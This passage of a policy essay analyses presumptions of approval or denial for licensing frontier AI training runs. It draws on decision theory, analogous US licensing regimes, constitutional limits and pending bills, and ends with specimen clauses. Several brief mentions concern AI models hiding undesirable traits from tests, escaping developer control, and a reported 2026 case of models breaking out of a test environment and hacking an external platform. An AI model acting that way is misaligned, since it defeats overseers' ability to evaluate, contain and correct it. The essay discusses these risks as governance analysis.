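An application may contain almost no useful information about the model's future abilities. The reviewer's estimate of risk then stays at its starting value, 2 percent in the example, and comparing it with the threshold gives the same answer for every such application. A legislature can make that comparison once for a whole class of runs and write the result into law as a presumption. It should presume denial if the typical risk for the class is above *B*/(*B* + *H*), and approval if it is below.

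Weak evidence barely changes this. If the review passes 95 percent of safe runs and 80 percent of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the risk only from 2 percent to 1.7 percent, still more than three times the threshold. Doubt about the quality of the review also matters. Suppose the reviewer thinks the review is equally likely to pass 5 percent or 60 percent of dangerous runs. For a single decision, the regulator should use the average, 32.5 percent, and therefore refuse, despite a 50 percent chance that the review is excellent. The developer in the first section, whose last forecast was badly wrong, has given the reviewer this kind of doubt.

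The law can set different presumptions for different kinds of frontier runs. In Kaplow's framework, any difference the authority can observe may justify a separate cutoff. Repeating an earlier run with corrected data probably poses less risk than a run that uses four times as much computation as any before it. A legislature could reasonably presume approval for the repeat and denial for the larger run, provided that reviewers can tell which kind of run an application proposes.

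### Harm that cannot be undone and benefits that can wait

The loss from a bad approval depends partly on what officials can do afterward. If they can stop a run halfway and delete the model, *H* may be small, and approval with close monitoring becomes more attractive. If a thief has copied the model, or the model has helped someone release a pathogen, stopping the run achieves little. A regulator can usually reverse a refusal by granting the license later, but by then the developer may have lost some or all of the benefit.

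When refusal only delays a run, waiting can be better than approving it now, even if the run passes the threshold. A run with a 0.3 percent chance of causing the $1 trillion loss has an expected value of about $2 billion if approved now. Waiting a year would cost, say, a tenth of the benefit, or about $500 million. But if research during that year revealed whether the run was dangerous, the regulator would avoid an expected loss of $3 billion. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of learning the answer is greater than about one in six.

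The argument depends on somebody doing the research. A regulator that refused every year while learning nothing would lose the benefit bit by bit and gain no safety. Delay can also cause permanent loss, since patients may die waiting for a model that would have helped to treat them, and a small developer may run out of money. A presumption of denial is easier to defend if a refused applicant can reapply soon and the regulator or someone else is working on the question that led to the refusal.

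### Who should produce the evidence

The burden of proof can also be assigned to reduce the cost of producing evidence. Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) models a lawsuit in which both parties know what the evidence shows and must decide whether to pay to present it. In the model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favorable, and the other party presents nothing. To keep costs down, a court should multiply each party's cost of making its case by the probability that its case is true, and put the burden on the party with the smaller product.

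Applied to training, this formula can, surprisingly, favor putting the burden of proof on the regulator. Suppose a developer would spend $20 million to show that a safe run is safe, and a regulator would spend $100 million to show that a dangerous run is dangerous. If 98 percent of runs are safe, putting the burden on developers costs an average of $19.6 million per application. Putting it on the regulator costs an average of only $2 million, because the regulator would have to make a case against only 2 percent of runs. At that rate, putting the burden on developers would be cheaper only if their showing cost less than one forty-ninth as much as the regulator's.

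But the formula includes only the cost of presenting evidence. The extra $17.6 million per application would be worth spending if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than about one in 57,000. Hay and Spier's model also requires the regulator to know everything the developer knows, but a regulator does not, and it may be unable to make a case against a dangerous run however much it spends.

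This difference in knowledge is the usual reason for placing the burden of proof on AI companies. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning in several earlier proposals, from safety cases to markets in which companies must buy compliance services. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which such schemes can work, and those conditions do not always hold. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Shifting the burden of proof* (2023) that independent auditors will probably have less money, expertise and access to the newest models than the developers they examine.

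Before a training run, the developer knows more than the regulator, but its advantage is smaller than for a finished product because it has not seen the model either. It knows its data, its methods and the results of its smaller experiments, which is a good reason to require it to share that information. This knowledge is a weaker reason to make the developer bear the risk of uncertainty that neither side can remove. A presumption of denial places that risk on the developer, so it must be justified by the difference between *H* and *B*.

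A result from the economics of litigation, however, supports putting the burden of proof on the regulator for some questions. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, found that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, putting the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on that behavior. The finding applies to past conduct, not to forecasts of what a new model will do. But an application may also raise questions about the past, such as whether the developer followed its security plan during its last training run. A law could put the burden on the regulator for those questions and still presume denial overall, as long as the regulator could inspect the developer's records.

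### Arguments for a presumption of denial

Wasil's main argument in *Shifting the burden of proof* is that approving a dangerous model could permanently destroy or disempower humanity, while holding back a safe one delays its benefits by years or decades. He was writing about tests on existing models, but noted that a full system modeled on drug regulation would probably also assess training runs before they began. In the terms used here, he is claiming that *H* is enormous and that refusal causes only delay. His conclusion follows if *q* is not negligible, which is the main point in dispute.

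He also argued that tests might never become reliable enough to catch all or nearly all of the risks, especially if models hide undesirable traits. A large share of dangerous runs would then pass, and passing would be weak evidence of safety. This argument is strongest when the danger is deception and weaker for abilities that tests can elicit directly. Wasil also acknowledged that progress might be gradual enough for people to notice failures in time.

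Andrea Miotti of the advocacy group ControlAI applied similar reasoning to companies' voluntary policies in *Taking control* (2023). Under a responsible scaling policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it builds larger ones, and continues unless the tests find them. Miotti objected that this presumes safety until someone proves danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must prove safety first. He proposed a global ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP except within a single international project. Companies training below that cap but above a lower threshold would have to show that the risks were acceptable.

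A later brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require a license for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and forbid developing systems that lack a safety case, a structured argument that the system will not cause the harms in question. It would also automatically approve developers who build applications on a licensed model without significantly increasing its capabilities. So even strong supporters of a presumption of denial for frontier training accept approval by default for work they consider low-risk.

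Some officials have held a milder version of this view. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. NTIA was discussing systems that were already being released. Its statement supports a burden of production on developers but does not recommend that the government refuse training runs.

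Opponents argue that nobody can prove an AI model safe, so a presumption of denial would amount to a ban. Wasil, a supporter, conceded that researchers could not yet say concretely what evidence would establish safety beyond a reasonable doubt, and wrote that regulators should err on the side of caution until they could. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more workable standard, under which developers would have to show that each kind of risk is below a limit set by the regulator, but would not need absolute proof. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also favors setting limits in advance, and argues that developers might then compete to produce better safety cases.

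A developer may still be unable to show that it meets a numerical limit. If it could run independent tests that each had the same chance of revealing a failure, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. For a limit of 0.5 percent, it would need about 600. Tests of AI models are rarely independent, and no laboratory can stage a real catastrophe several hundred times, so a regulator would have to rely partly on argument and judgment for either limit. But a developer has a far better chance of showing that it meets the looser one. A presumption of denial becomes a ban if no developer can meet the standard of proof, and a legislature can choose that standard.

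The threshold formula can be used to check that choice. With a benefit of $5 billion, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense only if the loss would be about $500 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year. Someone who expects a failure to kill a large part of humanity might accept that figure, but someone who is worried about a severe cyberattack should want a looser limit. A legislature that believes no developer can meet any acceptable limit for now should openly adopt a policy of denial, to spare developers the cost of hopeless applications.

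### Arguments for approval, or for no license at all

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the basis for the current voluntary oversight, credits American success in AI to removing "bureaucratic constraints." Under section 3, developers may give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models. The Congressional Research Service observes that the order continues an apparent move away from AI safety, such as making models share human values, and toward security against threats such as cyberattacks.

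The order does not address who should bear the burden of proof. Its design fits a belief that the serious harms come from release and that officials can deal with them once a model exists. That belief is reasonable for a model that would be dangerous only if the public had access to it, but it leaves out the pre-release risks Smith described, such as theft.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written before Ball joined the White House science office, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, outperformed many frontier models in math and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in the California bill they examine. It is also unclear whether the total should include, for example, compute used to generate training data or restart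 a failed run. They would instead regulate large developers as companies, using a trigger such as annual research spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what regulators should then require, so they are not arguing against licensing as such. But their argument weakens the case for presuming denial on the basis of compute alone. If many runs above the line are harmless, a regulator should start from a lower estimate of each run's risk, perhaps one low enough for approval, while dangerous runs below the line need no license at all. They also argue that the chief task of regulation for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A regulator could learn a good deal by approving runs on condition that developers report what they find, though one of those runs could cause serious harm.

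Many objections to a presumption of denial are objections to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Its strictest form forbids any activity that nobody has shown to be safe. Critics answer that this ignores the harm of doing without the activity. For example, a drug regulator that keeps a good medicine off the market may cause deaths, and these are harder to see than deaths from a bad medicine because nobody can name the patients the good one would have saved.

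The criticism is right about the strict form. As *H* grows without limit, the threshold shrinks toward zero, so a regulator that treated disaster as infinitely bad would have to refuse every run with any risk, even one likely to prevent other disasters. The approval threshold avoids this by counting forgone benefits, including safety benefits, in *B*. If the $5 billion run would also reduce the chance of some other $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, its benefit would rise to $15 billion and the threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 1.5 percent. A presumption of denial is compatible with this calculation if the applicant can use the run's benefits, as well as evidence of its safety, to overcome the presumption.

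Approval by default has its own weakness, because it discourages developers from testing for danger. If the regulator must approve unless it finds evidence of danger, a developer gains nothing by running a test that might produce that evidence. In Hay and Spier's model, the party without the burden of proof presents no evidence, but that party already knows what the evidence shows. A developer that never ran the test has nothing to conceal, so its silence reveals less than that party's would.

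A legislature can correct much of this by splitting the burden. It can require every applicant to run specified tests and submit the results, but still require the regulator to approve the run unless those results show a serious risk. This removes the advantage of skipping a listed test, but developers would still have little reason to investigate dangers that the list omits. A presumption of denial gives them a reason to investigate those dangers, though it also rewards them for presenting results selectively.

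### Rivals and an international pause

The approval threshold assumes that refusal brings neither harm nor benefit, so it leaves out the argument that a rival will build the same model anyway. Kaplow similarly simplifies by assuming that enforcement is perfect and free. He notes that this is plausible for a nuclear power plant, which a company can hardly operate in secret. A large data center is also difficult to hide, but a developer who is refused a license might move abroad, or a foreign competitor might build a comparable model.

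Suppose a careful developer applies for a run with a 1 percent chance of disaster. At the original stakes, approving it has an expected net loss of about $5 billion, so on that basis alone the regulator should refuse. But a refusal might lead a careless rival to train a similar model with a 2 percent chance of disaster and an expected net loss of about $15 billion. If approval would prevent the rival's run, the regulator should approve the careful one whenever refusal has more than about a one in three chance of leading to the rival's.

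The existence of a more dangerous rival supports approving a careful developer only if approval would prevent the rival's run. If the rival would train its model anyway, approving the careful developer adds a second risk. The benefit of approval may also be smaller, since the rival's model would provide some of it. Approval could also speed the rival up. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore have to explain how its own run would stop or delay the more dangerous one.

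An international pause makes it less likely that a refusal shifts training elsewhere. Miotti proposed a global limit on compute partly to end the race among companies. If the pause reduced the chance of a rival's run to 5 percent, the expected loss from such a run after a refusal would be less than $1 billion, and the regulator in the example should refuse. The pause helps less if its members cannot check on each other, and if only one country paused, the original argument would still largely hold.

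Approvals can also damage the pause, because other governments may respond to one country's license by issuing their own, and a careful run may then lead to a careless one elsewhere. In the example, each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance that a license leads to a careless run elsewhere adds about $1.5 billion to the expected cost of approval. A country in a pause therefore has a reason to presume denial that a country acting alone does not have. Other members might accept an exception more readily if they had agreed on the grounds for it beforehand.

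## Writing the presumption into a license rule

A legislature that has chosen a presumption still has to word it so that officials and judges apply it the same way. The export regulations do not define their presumptions, so they leave much of this undone. The drafter of a training rule has to decide who must supply evidence, who must persuade the agency, how convincing the evidence must be and what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The drafter should also settle whether the agency can approve part of a run or attach conditions, and who hears an appeal. American laws on satellites, drugs, chemicals and nuclear reactors differ on these points.

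### Models from other fields

A company that wants to photograph the Earth from a private satellite needs a license from the Secretary of Commerce. Under *License grant or denial* (2020), section 960.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary "will presume that the applicant will comply" with the law and the license. Only "specific, credible evidence to the contrary" defeats the presumption, and the Secretary must grant the license if the Secretary concludes that the applicant will comply.

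This is a clear presumption of approval, but it concerns compliance rather than safety. Other provisions and the license itself determine what the operator may do, so the Secretary only has to predict whether the operator will obey. A training rule could copy this approach if it set demanding conditions, such as requiring developers to stop a run when a test result crossed a limit. If the conditions were weak, a developer who was certain to comply could still build something dangerous.

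The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies both presumptions to the same drug. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin 30 days later unless the agency orders a halt, called a clinical hold. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval, which requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works and adequate tests of its safety. The presumption changes from approval to denial when the drug moves from a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers to the general public.

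Training, like a drug trial, comes before release. But people in a trial have agreed to take part, and doctors can usually stop giving them the drug. Nobody outside the developer has agreed to the risk that someone will steal the model or that it will escape control. A drafter who copies the 30-day rule for training therefore assumes that most of the harm will come after release.

In 2016, Congress reversed the default for new chemicals but kept the application process. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts production. Before the 2016 amendments, the manufacturer could go ahead if the EPA had not acted by the end of that period. Now production cannot start until the EPA makes a finding about the chemical's risk.

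Nuclear licensing is the strictest of the four. An applicant for a reactor license must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasonable assurance that the plant can operate without endangering public health and safety. The Commission's hearing rules normally place the burden of proof on the applicant.

| System | What decides the application | If the agency misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Private satellites | License unless there is specific, credible evidence of future non-compliance | Applicant may request the license, and the agency has three days to answer |
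| Drug trials | Trial proceeds unless the FDA finds grounds for a hold | Trial may start |
| Drug sales | Applicant must supply substantial evidence of effectiveness and adequate tests of safety | No sale |
| New chemicals before 2016 | Production proceeds unless the EPA acts | Production may start |
| New chemicals since 2016 | EPA must make a finding about risk | No production |
| Nuclear reactors | Applicant must give reasonable assurance of safety | No license |

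### Who must supply evidence and who must persuade

All of these systems, including those that favor approval, require the applicant to submit information. The FDA can put a trial on hold if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. A training rule that presumed approval would need a similar ground for refusal, or developers could benefit from omitting information. But an agency could use this power to block any run by continually asking for more reports. The law can reduce that risk by listing the required documents and giving the agency a short period, perhaps two weeks, to declare an application complete or name what is missing.

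The drafter should state who bears the burden of persuasion, as the nuclear rule does, because the word "presumption" alone does not settle it. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs civil trials in federal courts, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production. The party it is directed against must produce some evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays where it was. Rule 301 does not bind a licensing agency, but a judge might well interpret an undefined presumption the same way. A developer could then submit one plausible safety report and argue that the presumption of denial no longer applied.

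The satellite rule has a similar gap. Once the Secretary has specific, credible evidence that an applicant will break the rules, the presumption ends. The Secretary must still determine whether the applicant will comply, but section 960.7 doesn't specify whether to grant the license if the evidence is evenly balanced.

If a US statute requires a formal hearing but does not say who bears the burden of proof, the Administrative Procedure Act places it on whoever proposes an order. In *Director v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court read "burden of proof" in the Act to mean the burden of persuasion. A license applicant is usually the one proposing the order, so doubtful applications would probably be refused under such a statute. This default does not apply to most licensing decisions, because they do not involve a formal hearing.

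### Stating the standard of proof

Phrases borrowed from other laws can bring unexpected meanings. In drug law, "substantial evidence" means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. When a court reviews an agency's findings, the same phrase means only as much evidence as a reasonable person might accept, which can be less than "more likely than not." If a training law required "substantial evidence of safety" without defining the phrase, it could mean the equivalent of a clinical trial or one respectable report.

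"Reasonable assurance" is also vague, though a federal appeals court held in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976) that it did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The vagueness lets a regulator adjust its demands as knowledge improves, but makes it hard for developers to know what will satisfy the regulator.

The satellite standard describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mention probability. Applied to training, it would stop officials from refusing a run because of a general fear of AI. But the evidence also has to support a particular claim. In the imagined application from the first section, the developer's earlier mistake is specific, credible evidence that its forecasts are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the new model will exceed the agency's limits. The drafter should name the claim the evidence must support before choosing the standard.

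A rule with a numerical risk limit can also allow a run whose overall risk is above the limit. Suppose a law requires the developer to show that the chance of grave harm is more likely than not below 0.5 percent. The reviewer thinks there is a 60 percent probability that the run is well understood and has a 0.1 percent chance of causing grave harm, and a 40 percent probability that the developer has missed something and the chance is 5 percent. The developer meets the standard because the risk is probably below the limit. Yet the chance of grave harm, averaged over both possibilities, is 2.06 percent, more than four times the limit.

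The drafter can avoid this by applying the limit to the overall chance of harm, adjusted for the agency's doubts about the evidence. A higher standard of proof also helps, but less reliably, because it could still fail to account for a small probability of a very large risk.

### What silence means

Congress has twice ended a system in which an agency's silence meant permission. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which kept it from taking effect and kept the drug off the market. Congress required affirmative approval for new drugs in 1962 and made a similar change for chemicals in 2016.

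These reforms suggest that deemed approval is a poor choice when a mistake could cause serious harm, but they are weaker evidence that an agency's silence should count as refusal indefinitely. Chemical companies have complained of long waits since 2016. Under the amended law, if the EPA misses its deadline, it has to refund the manufacturer's fee but doesn't have to let production begin.

The satellite rule is a compromise. If the Secretary has not decided within 60 days of the notice that starts the clock, the applicant may request the license. The Secretary then has three days to grant it or refuse it based on specific, credible evidence, unless both sides agree to an extension. Officials learn from the request that they have missed the deadline, so an application cannot go through just because nobody noticed it. But the license still requires an official act, so if the Secretary ignored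 the request too, the license would not take effect under section 960.7, and the applicant would probably have to sue.

The choice matters most when applications exceed an agency's capacity. Suppose developers file three applications a month and the agency can review two. After a year, 12 of the 36 applications have had no review. If silence means approval, those 12 runs go ahead unexamined, while if it means refusal, the agency blocks them for reasons unrelated to their safety. Developers could also exploit deemed approval by all filing in the same week.

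Under a presumption of denial, an agency's silence should therefore mean no license, but a developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision. US law already lets courts compel an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, though such an order leaves the choice of outcome to the agency. A presumption of approval fits better with the satellite rule, though the final period should perhaps be longer than three days for a decision about a frontier model.

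### Approving part of a run

Agencies can grant limited approval instead of approving in full or refusing outright. When the EPA has too little information about a new chemical, it can allow production under limits, such as a cap on volume until the company completes further tests. Nuclear rules allow an operator to test a reactor at up to 1 percent of full power before receiving permission for full operation.

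An agency regulating AI training could similarly license the first 10²⁶ operations of a run of 4 × 10²⁶ and require tests before licensing the rest. The tests would replace part of the developer's forecast with evidence about the model. But risk may not grow in proportion to computation, and dangerous abilities could appear late in the run.

Approval in stages also puts pressure on the regulator to approve the later stages. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Supreme Court let the nuclear regulator issue a construction permit before it had resolved every safety question, because the plant would need a separate operating license. The dissenting justices warned that once a company had spent millions of dollars on a plant, the regulator would find it hard to refuse that license. A regulator would face similar pressure when a developer was halfway through an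 expensive training run.

The rule must also set a presumption for each checkpoint. If the developer has to persuade the agency before starting but may continue past a checkpoint unless the agency objects, the presumption changes from denial to approval during the run. This may be reasonable after good test results. But if the drafter intended a presumption of denial throughout, the license should expire at each checkpoint unless the agency renews it.

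### Who hears an appeal

A company that is refused an export license can appeal to the head of the agency that refused it. A company that is refused approval for a drug can request a hearing and then appeal to a federal appeals court. In nuclear licensing, people with a sufficient interest, such as some nearby residents, can also request a hearing to challenge an approval.

If only developers who are refused a license can appeal, officials who worry about being reversed have a reason to approve. A training law could let a public advocate or another government department challenge approvals too. An opponent could then file a weak challenge to keep a data center idle, so the law would need short deadlines or a rule that a run may start while the challenge is pending.

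An appeal can also change the effect of the presumption. Courts usually ask whether an agency's decision was reasonable, not whether they would have made the same one. In a doubtful case, both approval and refusal may be reasonable, so the court will uphold whatever the agency chose. The court might therefore fail to correct an official who misapplied the presumption. To prevent this, the law can create a specialist tribunal that decides the application again from the start and applies the same presumption. The tribunal would need its own technical staff, and few people have the expertise.

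### Constitutional limits in the United States

A presumption of denial would face its most serious legal challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are hostile to prior restraint, in which the government requires permission before someone can speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, and must either license it promptly or go to court. If training a model counted as speech in the way that showing a film does, a law that made developers prove their case first would probably be invalid.

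Developers could rely on First Amendment cases about computer code. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), another appeals court struck down export licensing for encryption source code as a prior restraint, though it withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case.

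The government could answer that training is an industrial process that uses thousands of chips, and that the license concerns its dangers and not any message. Even under *Junger*, the government has more room to regulate what code does than the ideas it expresses. And in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system unrelated to the content of speech does not need all the safeguards in *Freedman*, as long as officials follow adequate standards and courts can review their decisions. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether training a model is speech, so the outcome is uncertain.

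These cases favor a rule that defines covered runs by the amount of computation they use and has the agency judge them on the risks of physical harm, theft and loss of control. A license for releasing a model is probably more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the agency would be judging what the model can tell people. The drafter can reduce the legal risk further by setting firm deadlines, giving refused applicants quick access to a court, and stating that researchers need no license to publish their ideas.

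The Constitution also forbids the federal government to take away property or liberty without due process. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a benefit counts as property only if a person has a legitimate claim to it. A law under which the agency "shall" grant a license unless it finds a specified danger gives developers a stronger claim than one that leaves approval to the agency's discretion. A presumption of approval may therefore give developers more procedural rights.

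Once a developer has a license, its claim is stronger still. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts then weigh the developer's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. Before suspending a run, an agency would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to respond. In an emergency, it could stop the run first and hold the hearing soon afterward. If the evidence was secret, the developer would at least want an unclassified summary, as export applicants get when national security permits.

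### Current AI proposals

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), introduced by Sanders and Casar, has the strictest rule for training, which amounts to a policy of denial. The Standard reports that during the bill's pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations, and developers could not deploy systems they had not yet released.

Press accounts differ on what would replace the pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says companies would need authorization to develop or distribute qualifying models, and approval for each model before deployment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says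 companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions approval only for deployment.

These accounts may describe different parts of one system. A charter would permit the company to work on advanced AI, the company would tell the department about each new model in a plan, and a later approval would allow release. If so, the bill would license companies and releases without clearly requiring an individual license for each training run. If the department could reject a plan, the plan would work much like a license application. If not, the developer would have only a burden of production. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary, Sanders and Casar promised "model review processes" for both development and deployment,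 which suggests that they wanted some control over training.

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, so delays in staffing or rulemaking would keep training illegal. That gives AI companies a reason to press for quick appointments. A president who dislikes the law could also end the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing lenient rules.

ControlAI's proposed training license is closer to the individual license discussed here. An applicant would present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. The developer would have to produce evidence, and the ban on systems without a safety case implies a presumption of denial. But the proposal has no standard of proof, deadline or appeal, so a legislature would have to add them.

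The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would have covered some safety practices during training but let the government block only deployment. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that met certain other conditions. Developers would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results. The office could have prohibited deployment if it found that the developer had not sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

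The 2024 bill therefore put the burden of production on the developer and the burden of persuasion on the government. It set no standard of proof. The office had 90 days to complete a review but did not have to start one, and the bill banned deployment only after the office had prohibited it. The bill set no waiting period, so unless the Commerce Secretary created one by regulation, a developer could have submitted its results and released the model the same day. A developer whose model the office blocked could submit more material for a priority review or appeal to the Secretary, who had another 90 days to decide.

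Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a bill that would put a heavier burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show that more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, was foreseeable in the near term. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

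This procedure resembles the one in *Freedman* because the government has to go to court and the model stays available until a judge acts. It would probably be the easiest of these proposals to defend against a First Amendment challenge. But it concerns the release or use of a model, and a near-term risk would be very hard to show for a model that nobody has trained.

The Frontier Act would cover training. The House bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model's development or internal use as well as its deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A developer would need no permission to start training, so the secretary could stop a run only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk before it ended.

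| Proposal | Does it cover training? | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, during the pause; company charter afterward | Pause continues |
| ControlAI's training license | Yes | Not specified |
| Frontier Act | Yes, through emergency orders | Training continues |
| 2024 Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Safety standards only; power to block release | Release allowed |
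| Anthropic's draft | No; power to block release or use | Release allowed |

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Their majorities are too small to pass a licensing law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, those seats would leave Democrats 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

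President Trump has opposed binding safety rules and remains in office until January 2029. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto favors light regulation. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democrats are also divided over licensing and charters. According to the article, the 60-vote requirement will probably favor bipartisan bills such as the Frontier Act, under which the government must justify stopping a developer.

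None of the proposals had become law by early December. The Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them. The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause to top the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Crowell & Moring describes a related plan from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed and a bill Representative Ro Khanna intends to introduce, which would ban models capable of designing their own successors until federal safeguards exist.

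The Frontier Act would also need to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues summarize reporting that Representative Lori Trahan was revising it after the election and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The 2024 Act had already lapsed with an earlier Congress. Anthropic's text was still an early private draft when Baker Botts described it two days after the vote, and ControlAI's license remains a policy proposal rather than a bill.

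### Specimen clauses

The following clauses apply the lessons from the older laws. Their numbers are placeholders, so a legislature could, for example, replace the 0.5 percent limit with one based on its own estimates of benefit and harm.

A presumption of denial could read:

> (1) The Agency shall refuse a license for a frontier training run unless the applicant persuades it that the overall chance of grave harm from the run is below 0.5 percent. The Agency shall include its own uncertainty in that estimate. (2) The Agency may license part of a run or attach conditions. Permission for each part ends at its checkpoint unless the Agency renews it. (3) If the Agency does not decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application, the applicant has no license but may ask the court to order a decision. (4) An applicant may appeal a refusal to the Tribunal, which shall decide the application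 afresh under clause (1).

A presumption of approval could read:

> (1) The applicant must submit a security plan and the results of every test on the Agency's published list.
>
> (2) The Agency must then grant the license, with its standard conditions, unless specific, credible evidence about the run or the applicant persuades it that the overall chance of grave harm is 0.5 percent or more.
>
> (3) If the Agency does not decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, the applicant may request the license. The license takes effect 14 days after the request unless the Agency refuses it under paragraph (2).
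>
> (4) An applicant may appeal a refusal to the Tribunal, which must decide the application afresh under paragraph (2).

Both clauses use the same risk limit, but they require opposite decisions when the reviewer doesn't know enough to judge the risk. A reviewer with only general reasons to worry about larger models must refuse the license under the first and approve it under the second. The second clause also completes the satellite rule by making the license take effect if officials ignore the request.

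Under a mixed rule, which of these clauses applies depends on the size of the run, as it did with chip orders under the AI Diffusion Rule, or on events. A size rule needs a stable reference point. If the law presumed approval for any run up to twice the size of the last successful one, five successful runs in a row, each at the limit, would raise the limit to 32 times its original level without any developer facing a presumption of denial. The rule below avoids this by presuming approval only for runs no larger than one that the agency has already licensed under the stricter clause.

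The law should require similar methods and not rely on computation alone, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. It should also make the developer prove that its run qualifies. Otherwise, the dispute over danger will become a dispute over whether the run qualifies, with no rule for settling it.

Events are harder to define. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. A legislature might want such an escape to trigger a stricter presumption for all developers. But a developer that reported an escape would then make it harder for itself and its competitors to get their next licenses. The rule therefore needs penalties for hiding incidents, and someone other than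 the developer should decide whether an event has happened.

> (1) The presumption of approval applies if the applicant shows that its run will use substantially the same methods as a completed run licensed under the presumption of denial, and no more computation. The presumption of denial applies to every other run. (2) The computation counted for a run includes earlier runs that it continues, the generation of training data, and all other computation used to produce the model. (3) If the independent Incident Board finds that a frontier model has escaped its developer's control, or that someone has stolen one, the presumption of denial applies to every run for the next 180 days. The Board may renew this period after publishing its reasons. (4) A change of presumption applies to pending applications. It does not end a license already granted, but the Agency may suspend a run that shares the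 weakness the Board has identified. (5) A developer that knowingly conceals an incident from the Board may not receive a license for two years.

If the largest run completed under the stricter clause had used 10²⁶ operations, the developer who wants to use four times as many would have to overcome the presumption of denial. The agency would refuse the license because its two experts still disagree. A second developer repeating the 10²⁶ run with corrected data would start with a presumption of approval, but would lose that presumption if the Incident Board found, before the agency decided, that someone had stolen another company's model.

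## Evidence of safety before a model exists

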